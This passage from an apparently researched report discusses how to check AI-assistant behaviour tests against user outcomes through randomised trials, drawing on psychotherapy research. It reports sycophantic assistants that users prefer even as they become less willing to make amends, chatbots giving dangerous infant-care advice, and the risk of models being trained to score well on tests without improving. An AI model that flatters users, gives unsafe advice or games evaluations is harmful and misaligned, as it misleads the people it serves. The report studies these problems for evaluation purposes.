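| Alliance | Flückiger and colleagues | 0.28 | 8% |

The figures for CBT suggest that competence may matter more when the treatment is well defined and the outcome measured is the one it targets. But they come from only seven studies, and later research in ordinary clinics did not support them. In *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, Bergvall, Linde and colleagues (2024) rated therapists' technique and followed their patients' symptoms. According to ConsultantLive's *Study finds no link between therapist CBT skill and patient outcomes*, they found no evidence that improving technique would help patients.

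These weak correlations may understate the importance of technique. Researchers often train and supervise therapists until nearly all of them follow the manual well, which leaves differences in adherence too small to predict large differences in outcome. Assistants vary more in their behaviour, so tests of behaviour might predict outcomes better for them.

The evidence for the alliance is much more consistent. Flückiger and colleagues pooled 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients, and only 2% of the studies found a negative correlation between alliance and outcome. In 23 studies of internet therapy, the correlation was almost the same as in face-to-face therapy. But the correlation was 0.22 when researchers measured the alliance in the first five sessions and 0.30 when they measured it near the end, as one would expect if improvement strengthens the alliance. *Does Practice Make Perfect?*,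 a trial of a training course for therapists, cites a meta-analysis in which alliance and symptom reduction each predicted the other early in treatment.

*Psychological treatments for early psychosis can be beneficial or harmful* tried to separate the effect of the therapeutic alliance from patients' prognosis by statistical modelling, and concluded that the effect of therapy depended on the alliance. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, but it depends on the model's assumptions and does not show that any particular way of strengthening the alliance helps. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, for example, warm versions of an AI made people feel better understood without improving their average emotional health.

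### Good answers and what people do with them

The gaps between assistants are much easier to see in their behaviour than in users' outcomes. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) compared four chatbots on the same 222 questions, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" Physicians who did not know which chatbot had written which answer judged all 888 answers, rating an answer problematic if it fell below the standard of a qualified physician in the relevant specialty. They rated 21.6% of Claude's answers problematic, 27.5% of Gemini's, 31.5% of GPT-4o's and 43.2% of Llama's.

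On a scale from 1 to 5, the physicians gave Claude's answers an average of 4.02 and Llama's 3.38, with an SD of about 1.05. The standardised difference is

*d* = (4.02 − 3.38) / 1.05 ≈ 0.61

The difference of 0.61 SD in answers is much larger than any difference outcome trials have found between two chatbots' effects on mood. However, this SD measures variation among answers, not among people, so the difference could correspond to a tiny one in health.

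Draelos and colleagues measured only behaviour, under artificial conditions. Each test was one short question with no follow-up, and only one physician judged the answers to each question. The most common fault was failing to ask for information that a doctor would need, but some users might have volunteered that information in a longer conversation. The researchers calculate that if 5% of answers are unsafe, the rate they found for Claude, Americans receive more than two million unsafe answers a month. They do not estimate how many people act on those answers or come to harm.

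Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), tested how well people use language models' answers to medical questions. They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of patients, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and asked them to list the conditions each patient might have and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned people to use one of three language models or whatever sources they would normally use at home, then compared the participants' answers with those of doctors.

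| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Usual sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions listed per participant response (95% interval for the average) | 0.42 to 0.54 | 0.39 to 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.43 | 0.55 to 0.67 |

All three models did well when they received the full description, but the people using them listed fewer relevant conditions than people who looked things up in their usual way, and were no better at choosing a course of action. Command R+ came last when tested alone, first in conversation and last in participants' answers. Some of those differences are within the margin of error, but they give no reason to think that the model that does best alone is also the best for users.

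Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

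Medical exam questions and simulated users, two common substitutes for human testing, did not predict these results. The models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions while fewer than 20% of their users succeeded. When Bean and colleagues had language models play the participants, the simulated users named a relevant condition 61% of the time, compared with less than 35% for real people. Simulated users and real people also found different scenarios easy.

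This is a reason to be cautious about any test that relies on simulated users, including Transluce's. But Transluce graded what assistants wrote, which is easier to simulate than what a person will understand and do. Bean and colleagues also compared success across scenarios, and they had too few models (three) to test whether simulations rank models correctly.

The study is closer to an outcome trial than a test of behaviour is, because it measured people's decisions. But the patients were fictional, so nobody's health depended on those decisions. The study also used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models have more medical knowledge and may be better at asking for missing details, but higher exam scores alone would not show that their users make better decisions.

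### Why users' ratings are a poor guide

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied intentions in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In one of their experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either affirmed their actions or disapproved of them. The affirming AI endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems did. Immediately afterwards, its users rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than users of the disapproving AI did. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (interval 0.22 to 0.75).

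Yet they rated its responses higher in quality, trusted it more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. A company that chose between the two versions by asking users would have chosen the one that made users less willing to make peace.

Nobody followed the participants to see whether they apologised or whether their relationships suffered. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those the AI had disapproved of apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had affirmed. Writing a letter for researchers is closer to action than giving a rating, but it isn't the same as apologising to a friend. Some participants may also have been right in their conflict, and for them an apology would not have been the better outcome.

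The experiment had no neutral version, so part of the difference might come from disapproval making people more conciliatory. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took neutral responses as approval. When Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not lead people to blame the other person more.

Even so, user ratings are a questionable surrogate for outcomes. People usually rate advice before seeing its consequences, and they do not see what another assistant would have advised. They also like agreement and can mistake it for good judgment. Participants often described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view.

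Ratings can mislead even if satisfied users are better off than dissatisfied ones. Suppose assistant A satisfies 80% of its users and assistant B satisfies 60%, and their users' average scores on the 100-point WHO-5 well-being index are as follows.

| | Satisfied users | Dissatisfied users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 57.5 | 50 | 0.8 × 57.5 + 0.2 × 50 = 56 |
| Assistant B | 60 | 50 | 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 50 = 56 |

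Within each group, more satisfied users tend to have higher well-being, so a company that surveyed its users would find a reassuring correlation. But A satisfies more people without raising average well-being. This could happen if people in a good mood rate everything more highly and A satisfies some of the others by flattering them.

The damage may be greater when companies train models on users' ratings. Training then rewards whatever raises the ratings, including flattery, so the ratings become a worse guide to everything else. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably already happened.

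Patients' ratings of their alliance with their therapist seem to be an exception, since they predict outcomes fairly well. But the alliance includes agreement about goals and how to pursue them as well as a bond, and a good therapist does not simply go along with the patient. In an example from Flückiger and colleagues, a patient asks to be told what to do, and the therapist insists that they first need a shared understanding of the problem. Asking users whether an assistant helped them work on an agreed problem might therefore be a better surrogate for outcomes than a thumbs-up, although nobody has shown that it is.

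User ratings are still useful for finding answers that are rude, confusing or irrelevant. They also directly measure satisfaction, which matters in its own right.

### When a test of behaviour is enough

Some responses are plainly dangerous even without evidence from an outcome trial, because doctors already know what may happen if a parent follows them. In the study by Draelos and colleagues, several chatbots recommended giving infants water, which can fatally disturb the balance of salts in their blood. Gemini advised a mother with herpes to feed her baby milk from the affected breast, although a herpes infection is often fatal in infants.

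The number of people harmed by a type of dangerous answer is

answers given × share that people act on × share of those that cause harm

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 dangerous answers, people act on 10% of them, and 5% of those actions cause harm. Then 50 people are harmed. An update that halves the number of dangerous answers reduces this to 25, as long as the remaining answers are no more dangerous or persuasive than before. The real percentages are unknown, but the company can tell without them that fewer dangerous answers would be better.

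Waiting for outcomes would also be wrong, because a trial would have to let some parents receive advice that the researchers knew could kill a baby. No ethics committee should approve such a trial. Severe harms are also so rare that it would need an enormous number of parents.

The doctors who suppressed irregular heartbeats also thought they were removing an obvious danger. Their evidence was only that irregular beats and death went together, whereas infants have died after caregivers gave them water. Removing one piece of bad advice also has fewer possible side effects than giving someone a drug, but a whole new model changes many other answers too. A company can reasonably conclude that the new model is less dangerous in the respect it tested, but not that users are better off overall.

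A good test should also penalise unhelpful answers, or an assistant could pass by refusing everything. Draelos and colleagues required an acceptable answer to be relevant and helpful as well as safe.

The argument weakens as the path from response to harm grows longer. Encouraging a suicidal person to act is about as clearly harmful as giving water to a newborn. Endorsing a delusion is also very likely to be harmful, though the size of the effect is uncertain. But it is much harder to predict what months of mild flattery will do to someone's friendships, or whether a warmer tone will help lonely people. For flattery and warmth, a test of behaviour needs evidence that it predicts outcomes.

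### How to validate a test of behaviour

Researchers would need many randomised comparisons between assistants to provide that evidence, with a test score for every assistant and outcomes for its users. Each comparison gives one point on a graph, with the difference in test scores on one axis and the difference in outcomes on the other. *Correlation Between Early Time-to-Event Outcomes and Overall Survival* explains how cancer researchers use this method to check whether an early measure can replace survival. They fit a line through the points, which should have a clear slope and pass close to the origin, so that treatments with the same effect on the early measure have about the same effect on survival.

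The line can also show how much test scores must improve before researchers can expect any improvement in outcomes. *Surrogate endpoints in mature B-cell neoplasms*, an article on blood cancers, calls this the surrogate threshold effect. If the threshold for a sycophancy test were 30 percentage points, a company could not use a 10-point improvement in its new model to claim that users would benefit.

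Such a study would have to be large because the differences in outcomes are small. Suppose researchers run 20 trials with 5,000 people per group, and the differences in test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 50 percentage points. The standard error of each difference in outcomes is √(2/5,000) = 0.02 SD. If the points scatter around the line only by chance, the researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a slope of about 0.04 SD of benefit per 50-point improvement in the test. The trials would need 200,000 people in total, which is feasible for a large AI company but not for most universities. Adjusting for participants' starting scores would reduce the number.

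The published trials provide only a few points for such a graph. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, versions with very different sycophancy scores had the same average effect on emotional health, which suggests a nearly flat line for that outcome over a month. One trial cannot establish the slope, and the line could be steeper for other outcomes or for people in crisis.

A test that predicts outcomes for one kind of change to an assistant may not predict them for another. *Timing and extent of response in colorectal cancer* emphasises that validation is specific to the disease and the treatment. The trials should therefore include assistants that differ in their instructions, training and makers, and should recruit vulnerable users as well as the general public. Researchers could then use the line fitted to these trials to predict the result of a new one before running it, which would be a stricter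 check than fitting a line to existing results.

Researchers would also need to repeat some of the outcome trials as models change. Once a test has been shown to predict outcomes, companies have a reason to train their models to do well on it, and a model may then improve on the test questions without improving in ordinary conversations. Keeping some of the questions secret would make this less likely, but researchers would still need new outcome data to check whether the test still predicted outcomes.

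## Trial designs that could detect a difference and show its cause

To check a behavioural test against outcomes, researchers need trials that can detect differences of around 0.05 SD and trace them to something a company changed. The trial by Kirk and colleagues came close, but only for one trait in an older model. Researchers can design around most of the remaining obstacles, but each solution adds expense, takes more time or makes the trial less realistic.

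### Changing one thing at a time

If researchers randomly assigned people to ChatGPT or Claude and Claude's users did better, the result would help anyone choosing between the two, but Claude's alignment would be only one possible reason. Others include knowledge, tone, memory and price, if one company cuts off free users after a few messages.

Psychotherapy researchers faced the same problem, because a treatment such as CBT has many parts. They ran component studies, which compare a therapy with a version that has one part removed (a dismantling study) or added (an additive study). The rest of the treatment stays the same, so a difference in outcome suggests that this part caused it.

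By 2016 researchers had published only 16 such studies of therapy for adult depression, with 22 comparisons. Patients who received the full treatment did better by an average of 0.21 SD (interval 0.03 to 0.39) than those whose treatment lacked one component. A therapist can't use that average to decide which component to keep, because the studies covered 15 components and only four appeared in more than one comparison. One study was large enough to detect a small effect, and it found that CBT worked better with added training in emotion regulation. None of the others could have detected an effect below 0.55 SD. Detecting an effect of 0.55 SD takes about 52 patients per group, while detecting one of 0.21 SD takes about 356.

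In 2001, Ahn and Wampold reviewed 27 component studies across several disorders, found little sign that specific ingredients made a difference, and concluded that common factors mattered more. But the studies were so small that they would probably have missed the effects of most ingredients that worked.

Engineers can alter a model more cleanly than a therapist can drop part of a treatment. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them at each of its layers. Kirk and colleagues used other models to write about 16,000 training examples, each with a warm and a cold reply to the same message. From these they trained a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that makes warm replies more likely when the researchers add it to the activations at one middle layer, and cold replies more likely when they subtract it. The altered activations are

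*a* + λ*v*

where *a* stands for the model's own activations, *v* for the vector and λ for the dose. The five versions in the trial had doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

Researchers can use a numerical dose to test whether equal steps produce equal changes in behaviour. In a preliminary study, Kirk and colleagues had 297 people rate conversations, and perceived warmth rose steadily with the dose. Kirk and colleagues also found effects that did not rise steadily, such as attachment, which peaked at a dose of 0.5. A trial that used only doses of 0 and 1 would have missed that peak.

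Steered models are also harder to talk out of their assigned behaviour than models following written instructions. The researchers simulated users who asked the AI to change its style halfway through a conversation, for example to "act more like a tool". Models following written instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of warmth, and the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. But this check used doses of 1.5 in either direction, stronger than any in the trial, so participants may have been able to sway the milder versions.

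Steering can still change more than one trait. The steered model stayed within 2% to 5% of the original on most of 12 standard benchmarks, but its sycophancy rose with its warmth. If users of the warm versions had fared worse, researchers could not have told whether the warmth or the sycophancy caused it.

Adding a second vector for sycophancy might separate its effects from those of warmth. Researchers would assign a quarter of participants to each combination: warm and flattering, warm and frank, cold and flattering, or cold and frank. Every participant then counts towards both comparisons, so testing the second trait requires no extra people. Testing whether flattery does more harm when it comes from a warm assistant would require about four times as many people, if that extra harm is as large as each trait's own effect.

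Outsiders can steer open-weight models, but they need a company's help to steer its private ones. Steering also tests the effect of a trait rather than a training method, so a company that claims its new alignment training makes users better off has to test the training itself.

### One trained model is like one therapist

Suppose the company trains one copy of a pretrained model with its old alignment method and another with its new one, then gives each model to 50,000 people. If users of the second model do better, the new method may be the reason, but chance in training may also have contributed. A number called the random seed determines, among other things, the order of the training examples, and a different seed would have produced a slightly different model.

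The company's trial resembles one in which one therapist delivers all the CBT and another delivers all the psychodynamic therapy. If the CBT patients do better, the cause could be the therapy or the therapist, and adding more patients would not show which.

Some therapists' patients do better than others'. Mehta, Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression*, analysed 254 patients of 59 therapists in a Dutch trial and found that the therapist accounted for 3% to 8% of the variation in outcomes. They put the average across studies at about 5%. Even a small percentage can matter to patients. In one study they cite, 77% of the patients of above-average therapists recovered, compared with 46% for below-average ones.

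Models trained in the same way differ too, at least in tests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) gave small models further training on ordinary questions and answers, repeated each run with five random seeds, and measured how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds, although some of that spread came from randomness in how the models generate replies. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that results varied between identical runs about twice as much as the usual error bars implied, and concluded that it had been reporting differences too small for its measurements to resolve.

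Results may vary less between full pretraining runs. In *PolyPythias* (2025), 50 pretraining runs of small models were mostly very consistent, with a few outliers. All these studies measured model performance, and nobody has measured how much users' welfare varies between training runs.

The correction for patients who share a therapist, 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, shows why this variation matters. Dividing one model's *m* users by it gives the number of independent people they are worth:

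*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC)

As the number of users per model, *m*, grows, their effective sample size approaches 1/ICC. If models varied as much as therapists, with an ICC of 0.05, one model's users would count as at most 20 independent people, whether it had 500 users or 50 million. Even with unlimited users, a company would need about 15.7 × ICC / *d*² models per group to detect a difference of *d* between two training methods.

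| SD of users' average outcome between training runs | ICC | One model's users are worth at most | Models per group to detect 0.05 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.05 | 20 people | 314 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 100 people | 63 |
| 0.03 | 0.001 | 1,000 people | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10,000 people | 1 |

The therapists' figure in the first row is almost certainly too high for models. Kirk's warm and cold versions behaved far more differently than two runs of one recipe would, yet their effects on emotional health were within about 0.05 SD of each other. The bottom two rows give a more plausible range. But a trial with one model per group cannot estimate how much the effects vary between runs of the same recipe, so its confidence interval omits that variation and is too narrow for a claim about the method.

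*Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) gives a minimum of four clusters per group for a p-value below 0.05 when the test relies only on the random assignment. A cluster here would be a trained model with its users. There are 70 ways to split eight models into two groups of four. If the training method being tested made no difference, the four models trained with it would be the best four or the worst four in 2 of those 70 splits, or 2.9%. With three models per group, the figure is 2 in 20, or 10%, so the result would not be significant even if every model in one group did better than every model in the other.

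Repeating a whole training process is expensive. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a set of fairly small open models, estimated that training with 25 random seeds would cost about $10 million, and trained each model once. No company is likely to pretrain a leading model eight times for a trial. A company could instead start from one pretrained model and repeat only the alignment training, which costs much less, but the result might not apply to its next pretrained model.

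Training several pretrained models both ways would make the result more general. Therapy researchers call this a crossed design, in which every therapist delivers every treatment, as opposed to a nested design, in which each therapist delivers only one. In *Orthogonal Factorial Designs for Trials of Therapist‐Delivered Interventions*, Walwyn, Bailey and colleagues (2026) describe a British trial of 510 patients in which counsellors delivered counselling and other therapists delivered CBT. They suggest that some counsellors could have learned both treatments, which would have separated the therapist's effect from the treatment's and required fewer patients.

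In a crossed trial, a pretrained model that happens to suit users raises both groups' scores equally. The simulations in *Assessing potential sources of clustering in individually randomised trials* support this reasoning. When therapists treated both groups equally, the false positive rate stayed at 5% even if the analysis ignored who had treated whom. The simulations assumed that the treatments had the same effect whoever delivered them. But a training method might help one pretrained model and not another, so a company would still need to test its method on several pretrained models before claiming that it works in general.

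None of this applies when the company only wants to know which of two finished models is better for users. Every user will receive an exact copy of a tested model, so the trial needs only one of each.

### Recruiting through a staged release

Digital treatment has made trials somewhat larger. Schuster and colleagues found a median of 181 patients in trials of internet treatment for depression, compared with 106 across all the trials they examined. AI companies could run far larger trials, because they often give an update to a small share of users before releasing it to everyone. If a company chooses those users at random, it has two comparable groups at almost no cost.

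Say that 100,000 users get the new model, another 100,000 keep the old one, and 10% of each group answer a well-being questionnaire two months later. With 10,000 answers per group, the standard error is

√(2 / 10,000) ≈ 0.014 SD

The 95% interval extends 0.028 SD on either side of the estimate, and the minimum detectable difference is 0.04 SD. This estimate is more precise than that of any trial of assistants so far.

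The 90% who did not answer are a bigger problem than chance. If scores follow a bell curve, the happier half of users average 0.8 SD above the overall mean and the unhappier half average 0.8 SD below it. Suppose the two models have identical effects. Among users of the old model, 10% of each half answer. Among users of the new one, 11% of the happier half answer and 9% of the unhappier half, perhaps because discontented users have stopped opening the app. The average among those who answer about the new model is then

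(11 × 0.8 − 9 × 0.8) / 20 = 0.08 SD

above the true mean. The company would see a highly significant benefit that does not exist. Comparing response rates would not expose the error, since exactly 10% of each group answered.

Researchers can remove most of the bias by asking people to take part before assigning them to groups. If 10% of 200,000 users agree and fill in a first questionnaire, the researchers can randomly split those 20,000 people into two groups. Volunteers may still differ from other users, which limits whom the result applies to, but they differ in the same way in both groups. Bias can then come only from people who drop out later. If 86% of the happier half and 84% of the unhappier half of one group finish, the same two-point gap in completion shifts that group's average by only 0.009 SD. The minimum detectable difference rises slightly, from 0.040 to 0.043 SD before adjustment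 for first scores. Paying people to finish also helps limit dropout. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour, and 91% of those who had at least one conversation completed the final session.

Researchers can use hospital and death records to measure outcomes without questionnaires. With records for all 100,000 people in each group, they could detect a halving of an event that happens to one user in 1,000, but not one in 10,000. If only the 20,000 volunteers allow access to their records, researchers could not detect a halving of even the more common event. Companies could ask for permission when people open an account, but many would refuse, and they might be the people with the most to keep private.

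A staged release also ends the comparison when the second group gets the new model. To study effects over six months, the company would have to keep some users on the old model for that long, and they may complain that everyone else has a better one.

### When the model affects only a few users

Most people use an assistant for practical tasks, so a change in how it handles personal problems may never reach them. If the new model improves the well-being of a tenth of users by 0.3 SD and does nothing for the rest, the average rises by

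0.10 × 0.3 = 0.03 SD

If the choice of assistant changes an outcome by 0.3 SD for a tenth of users and has no effect on the rest, the average difference is 0.03 SD, and detecting it takes about 17,400 people per group. A trial that recruited only the affected users would need 174 per group. Researchers won't know exactly who those users are, but a sample in which half are affected would show an average difference of 0.15 SD and need only about 700 per group.

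In the sample that Kirk and colleagues matched to the UK census, 4% of people, or about 80, used AI every day for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. Two groups of 40 could detect only a difference of 0.63 SD or more, so a trial of the general public tells very little about such users. A company could find thousands of them by inviting people who used its product heavily in the previous month. It should select them by their use before the trial, because the assigned model may change how much people use the product. If a warm model draws lonely people into heavy use, its heavy users would already have been lonelier before the trial than the heavy users of a cold model.

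Researchers can correct for the dilution that occurs when people use several assistants. Suppose 80% of those assigned to assistant B mainly use B, but so do 10% of those assigned to A. The assignment has then changed the main assistant of only 70% of participants. If the groups differ by 0.035 SD, the effect on those people is about 0.035 / 0.7 = 0.05 SD, assuming the assignment affected nobody in any other way. The uncertainty is also divided by 0.7, so the trial needs about twice as many people as it would if everyone complied.

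Researchers could reduce this mixing between trial groups by assigning each workplace to a single assistant, but Hemming and Taljaard warn that doing so often increases the required sample size more than the mixing does. With 50 people per workplace and an intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.05, the trial would need 3.45 times as many people as one that assigned individuals and had no mixing.

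### Is it fair to assign someone the less safe model?

A worse assistant could hurt heavy and vulnerable users most. Ethics committees generally accept random assignment when experts do not know which option is better. Experts can reasonably disagree about a warm tone or mild flattery, so a trial could compare assistants that differ in these ways. No trial should give anyone an assistant that encourages suicidal people to act on their thoughts, because experts agree that such an assistant is worse.

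During a staged release, everyone already has the old model and only some users can have the new one at first, so choosing them by lottery treats people no worse than a queue would. This justification no longer applies if the company could upgrade everyone but holds some users back for the trial. It would then be withholding a model it believes to be safer, which it could justify only by admitting that it doesn't know whether the model is safer. In many cases that would be honest. Doctors, for example, believed that suppressing irregular heartbeats saved lives until the CAST trial showed otherwise. But the company couldn't honestly claim uncertainty if the old model were known to give dangerous answers and the new one were not.

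Researchers can include people with a history of psychosis or suicide attempts if the trial adds protection instead of removing it. One group would use the current product, and the other would use the same product with an extra check for replies that endorse delusions. No participant would have less protection than they would outside the trial. Because this design only allows comparisons with the current product, it could not show whether an existing safeguard was worth having.

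All participants should have the same crisis safeguards, even though this makes the assistants more alike and could hide part of the difference between the products as sold. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a "Report Harm" button that ended the conversation and alerted the researchers, and participants used it only for technical problems. The researchers also explained the study's purpose at the end and provided resources on relationships with AI. A trial of vulnerable people would need more protections, including an independent board that could see the results by group and stop the trial.

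If a participant's depression score rises sharply, the researchers should offer them a different assistant and other help. They should also record the switch as a bad outcome. Otherwise the group with the worse assistant could look healthy at the end of the trial because the researchers had helped its worst cases.

### Models that disappear before the results

The trial of a chatbot for new and expectant mothers began enrolling in 2023, and its results appeared in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had released a successor by November. By the time a two-year trial of Fable 5 ended, few people would still be using the model.

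With a standing trial, researchers would not have to start from scratch with every release. They would keep a permanent panel of volunteers and use the same questionnaires and assignment procedure throughout. When a company released a new model, they would add it as another group and randomly assign new volunteers among the models then available. They would drop models that were clearly worse or had left the market. Medical researchers use the same approach, called a platform trial, to test a series of drugs.

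A trial of successive models has to compare people who joined at the same time, because mood varies with the seasons and the news. Otherwise, a model introduced in December could appear to worsen mood compared with one that people tried in June. The trial therefore has to keep at least one older model running alongside each new one. If no model runs long enough to be compared directly with all the later ones, researchers can add up a chain of comparisons, but the uncertainty grows with each one. If each comparison has a standard error of 0.015 SD, a chain of four has a standard error of 0.03 SD, and its 95% interval extends almost 0.06 SD either side.

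An ongoing trial that made 12 independent comparisons a year between equally good models, each tested at the 5% significance level, would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm each year. The researchers would need to use a stricter threshold or repeat any surprising comparison before announcing the result.

Some harms may take a year to appear, longer than a model stays current. To study those, researchers could assign people to use a company's latest model for a year, switching them to each new release. The trial would test the company's way of developing assistants, which probably changes more slowly than its models, but it could not show which release caused any harm.

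### Keeping participants unaware

Researchers can keep patients from knowing what a psychotherapy trial is testing, even though the patients know who their therapist is. The trial protocol *How to customize a bona fide psychotherapy for generalized anxiety disorder?* describes a patient-blinded comparison of two slightly different versions of the same therapy. Twenty therapists would treat four patients each, alternating between the versions, so a patient would have little reason to suspect that another version exists.

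A company can go further by putting both models behind the same name and the same screen. In the trial of Woebot, people could not tell whether a language model or fixed rules had produced the replies they received. But participants notice some differences even when researchers carefully hide the label. When Kirk and colleagues asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, people whose version had memory gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the others. Even when the AI had no memory, users of the warm versions rated it 13.2 points higher on this question.

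A trial that tests how a warm tone affects people cannot hide the tone from them, so researchers can hide only which version they expect to be better. Existing users who get the new model may also notice that their assistant has changed, while the others notice nothing. Changing the app's name or colours for both groups on the day the trial starts would give everyone a reason to think they had something new.

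Researchers should ask participants after about a week which version they think they have and whether they expect it to help. Asking at the end is less informative, because people who feel better by then may conclude that they had the better version.

### A trial that companies could run

The Dutch D\*Phase trial, which compared CBT with a short psychodynamic therapy for depression, is a useful model for a protocol. Miggiels, ten Klooster and colleagues (2021), in *The D\*Phase-study*, set the non-inferiority margin at 5 points on an 84-point depression questionnaire, or 0.30 SD. They calculated that they needed 268 patients and planned for 308 to allow for dropout. About 40 therapists were to take a three-day course in each therapy and find out which one a patient would receive only shortly before treatment began. The therapists filled in a questionnaire about their allegiance to each therapy,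 and the researchers recorded every session to check that patients received the intended therapy.

*The DPhase-study* (Miggiels, ten Klooster and colleagues, 2025) compared psychodynamic therapy with CBT in 290 patients and reported a difference of 1.62 points in favour of the psychodynamic therapy, with an interval from −1.82 to 5.05. By the study's margin, the psychodynamic therapy was therefore no worse than CBT, and this also held among patients who had received the treatment as planned.

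A trial of assistants should copy most of this design but not its margin, which is about as large as the whole benefit of therapy over ordinary care. DPhase also had no follow-up after treatment in its main comparison, and its results appeared more than eight years after the first patients enrolled. CBT was still in use by then, but a trial of assistants has to produce results faster.

The following trial would test whether training a model to be less sycophantic makes its regular users less emotionally dependent on it without lowering their well-being.

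| Feature | Plan |
|---|---|
| Arms | The company's current alignment training, or the same training plus a stage that reduces sycophancy |
| Models | Eight per arm, each with a different seed, all from one pretrained model and with the same prompt, memory, price and crisis safeguards |
| Participants | Adults who discuss personal matters with the assistant at least weekly, excluding people in a current crisis or with a history of psychosis |
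| Outcomes after six months | Well-being on the WHO-5, and emotional dependence on the assistant |
| Margin | A shortfall of 0.05 SD in well-being, or 1 point on the WHO-5 if its SD is 20 |
| Sample | 12,000 recruits per arm, 1,500 for each model |
| Ownership | The company trains and runs the models, and an independent trials unit controls assignment, data and analysis |

The new training would pass if dependence were significantly lower and the whole confidence interval for well-being lay above −0.05 SD. Requiring both results prevents the company from claiming success if the training reduces dependence but harms users' well-being. The trial would also report how many people in each arm deteriorated, but it would be too small to compare rates of suicide or psychosis.

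The sample has to allow for differences between people and between models. With *n* people finishing and *k* models in each arm, the standard error is roughly

√(2 × [(1 − *r*²) / *n* + ICC / *k*])

If 10,000 people per arm finish, first and final scores correlate at 0.5, and the ICC is 0.0005, this comes to 0.0166 SD. Because 16 models give only a rough estimate of how much models vary, 80% power requires a true difference of about 3.01 standard errors instead of the usual 2.80:

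3.01 × 0.0166 ≈ 0.05 SD

The ICC is a guess. If it were 0.002, the trial could detect only differences of at least 0.08 SD, and adding users would barely improve its sensitivity. A small pilot with several seeds would help estimate the ICC, so it would be worth running before the company trains all 16 models.

If one in ten people agreed to take part, the company would need to invite about 240,000 to recruit 24,000. At the rate Kirk and colleagues paid, four ten-minute questionnaires would cost £8 per person, or £192,000 in all. Training 16 models and running them unchanged for six months would probably cost far more. The company would learn about a method it might still be using after withdrawing all 16 models.

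The trials unit should write the protocol with researchers who expect the new training to help and others who expect it to have no effect or backfire. The company could comment on the protocol but not veto it. Its contract should let the trials unit publish whatever it finds and allow only the safety board to stop the trial early.
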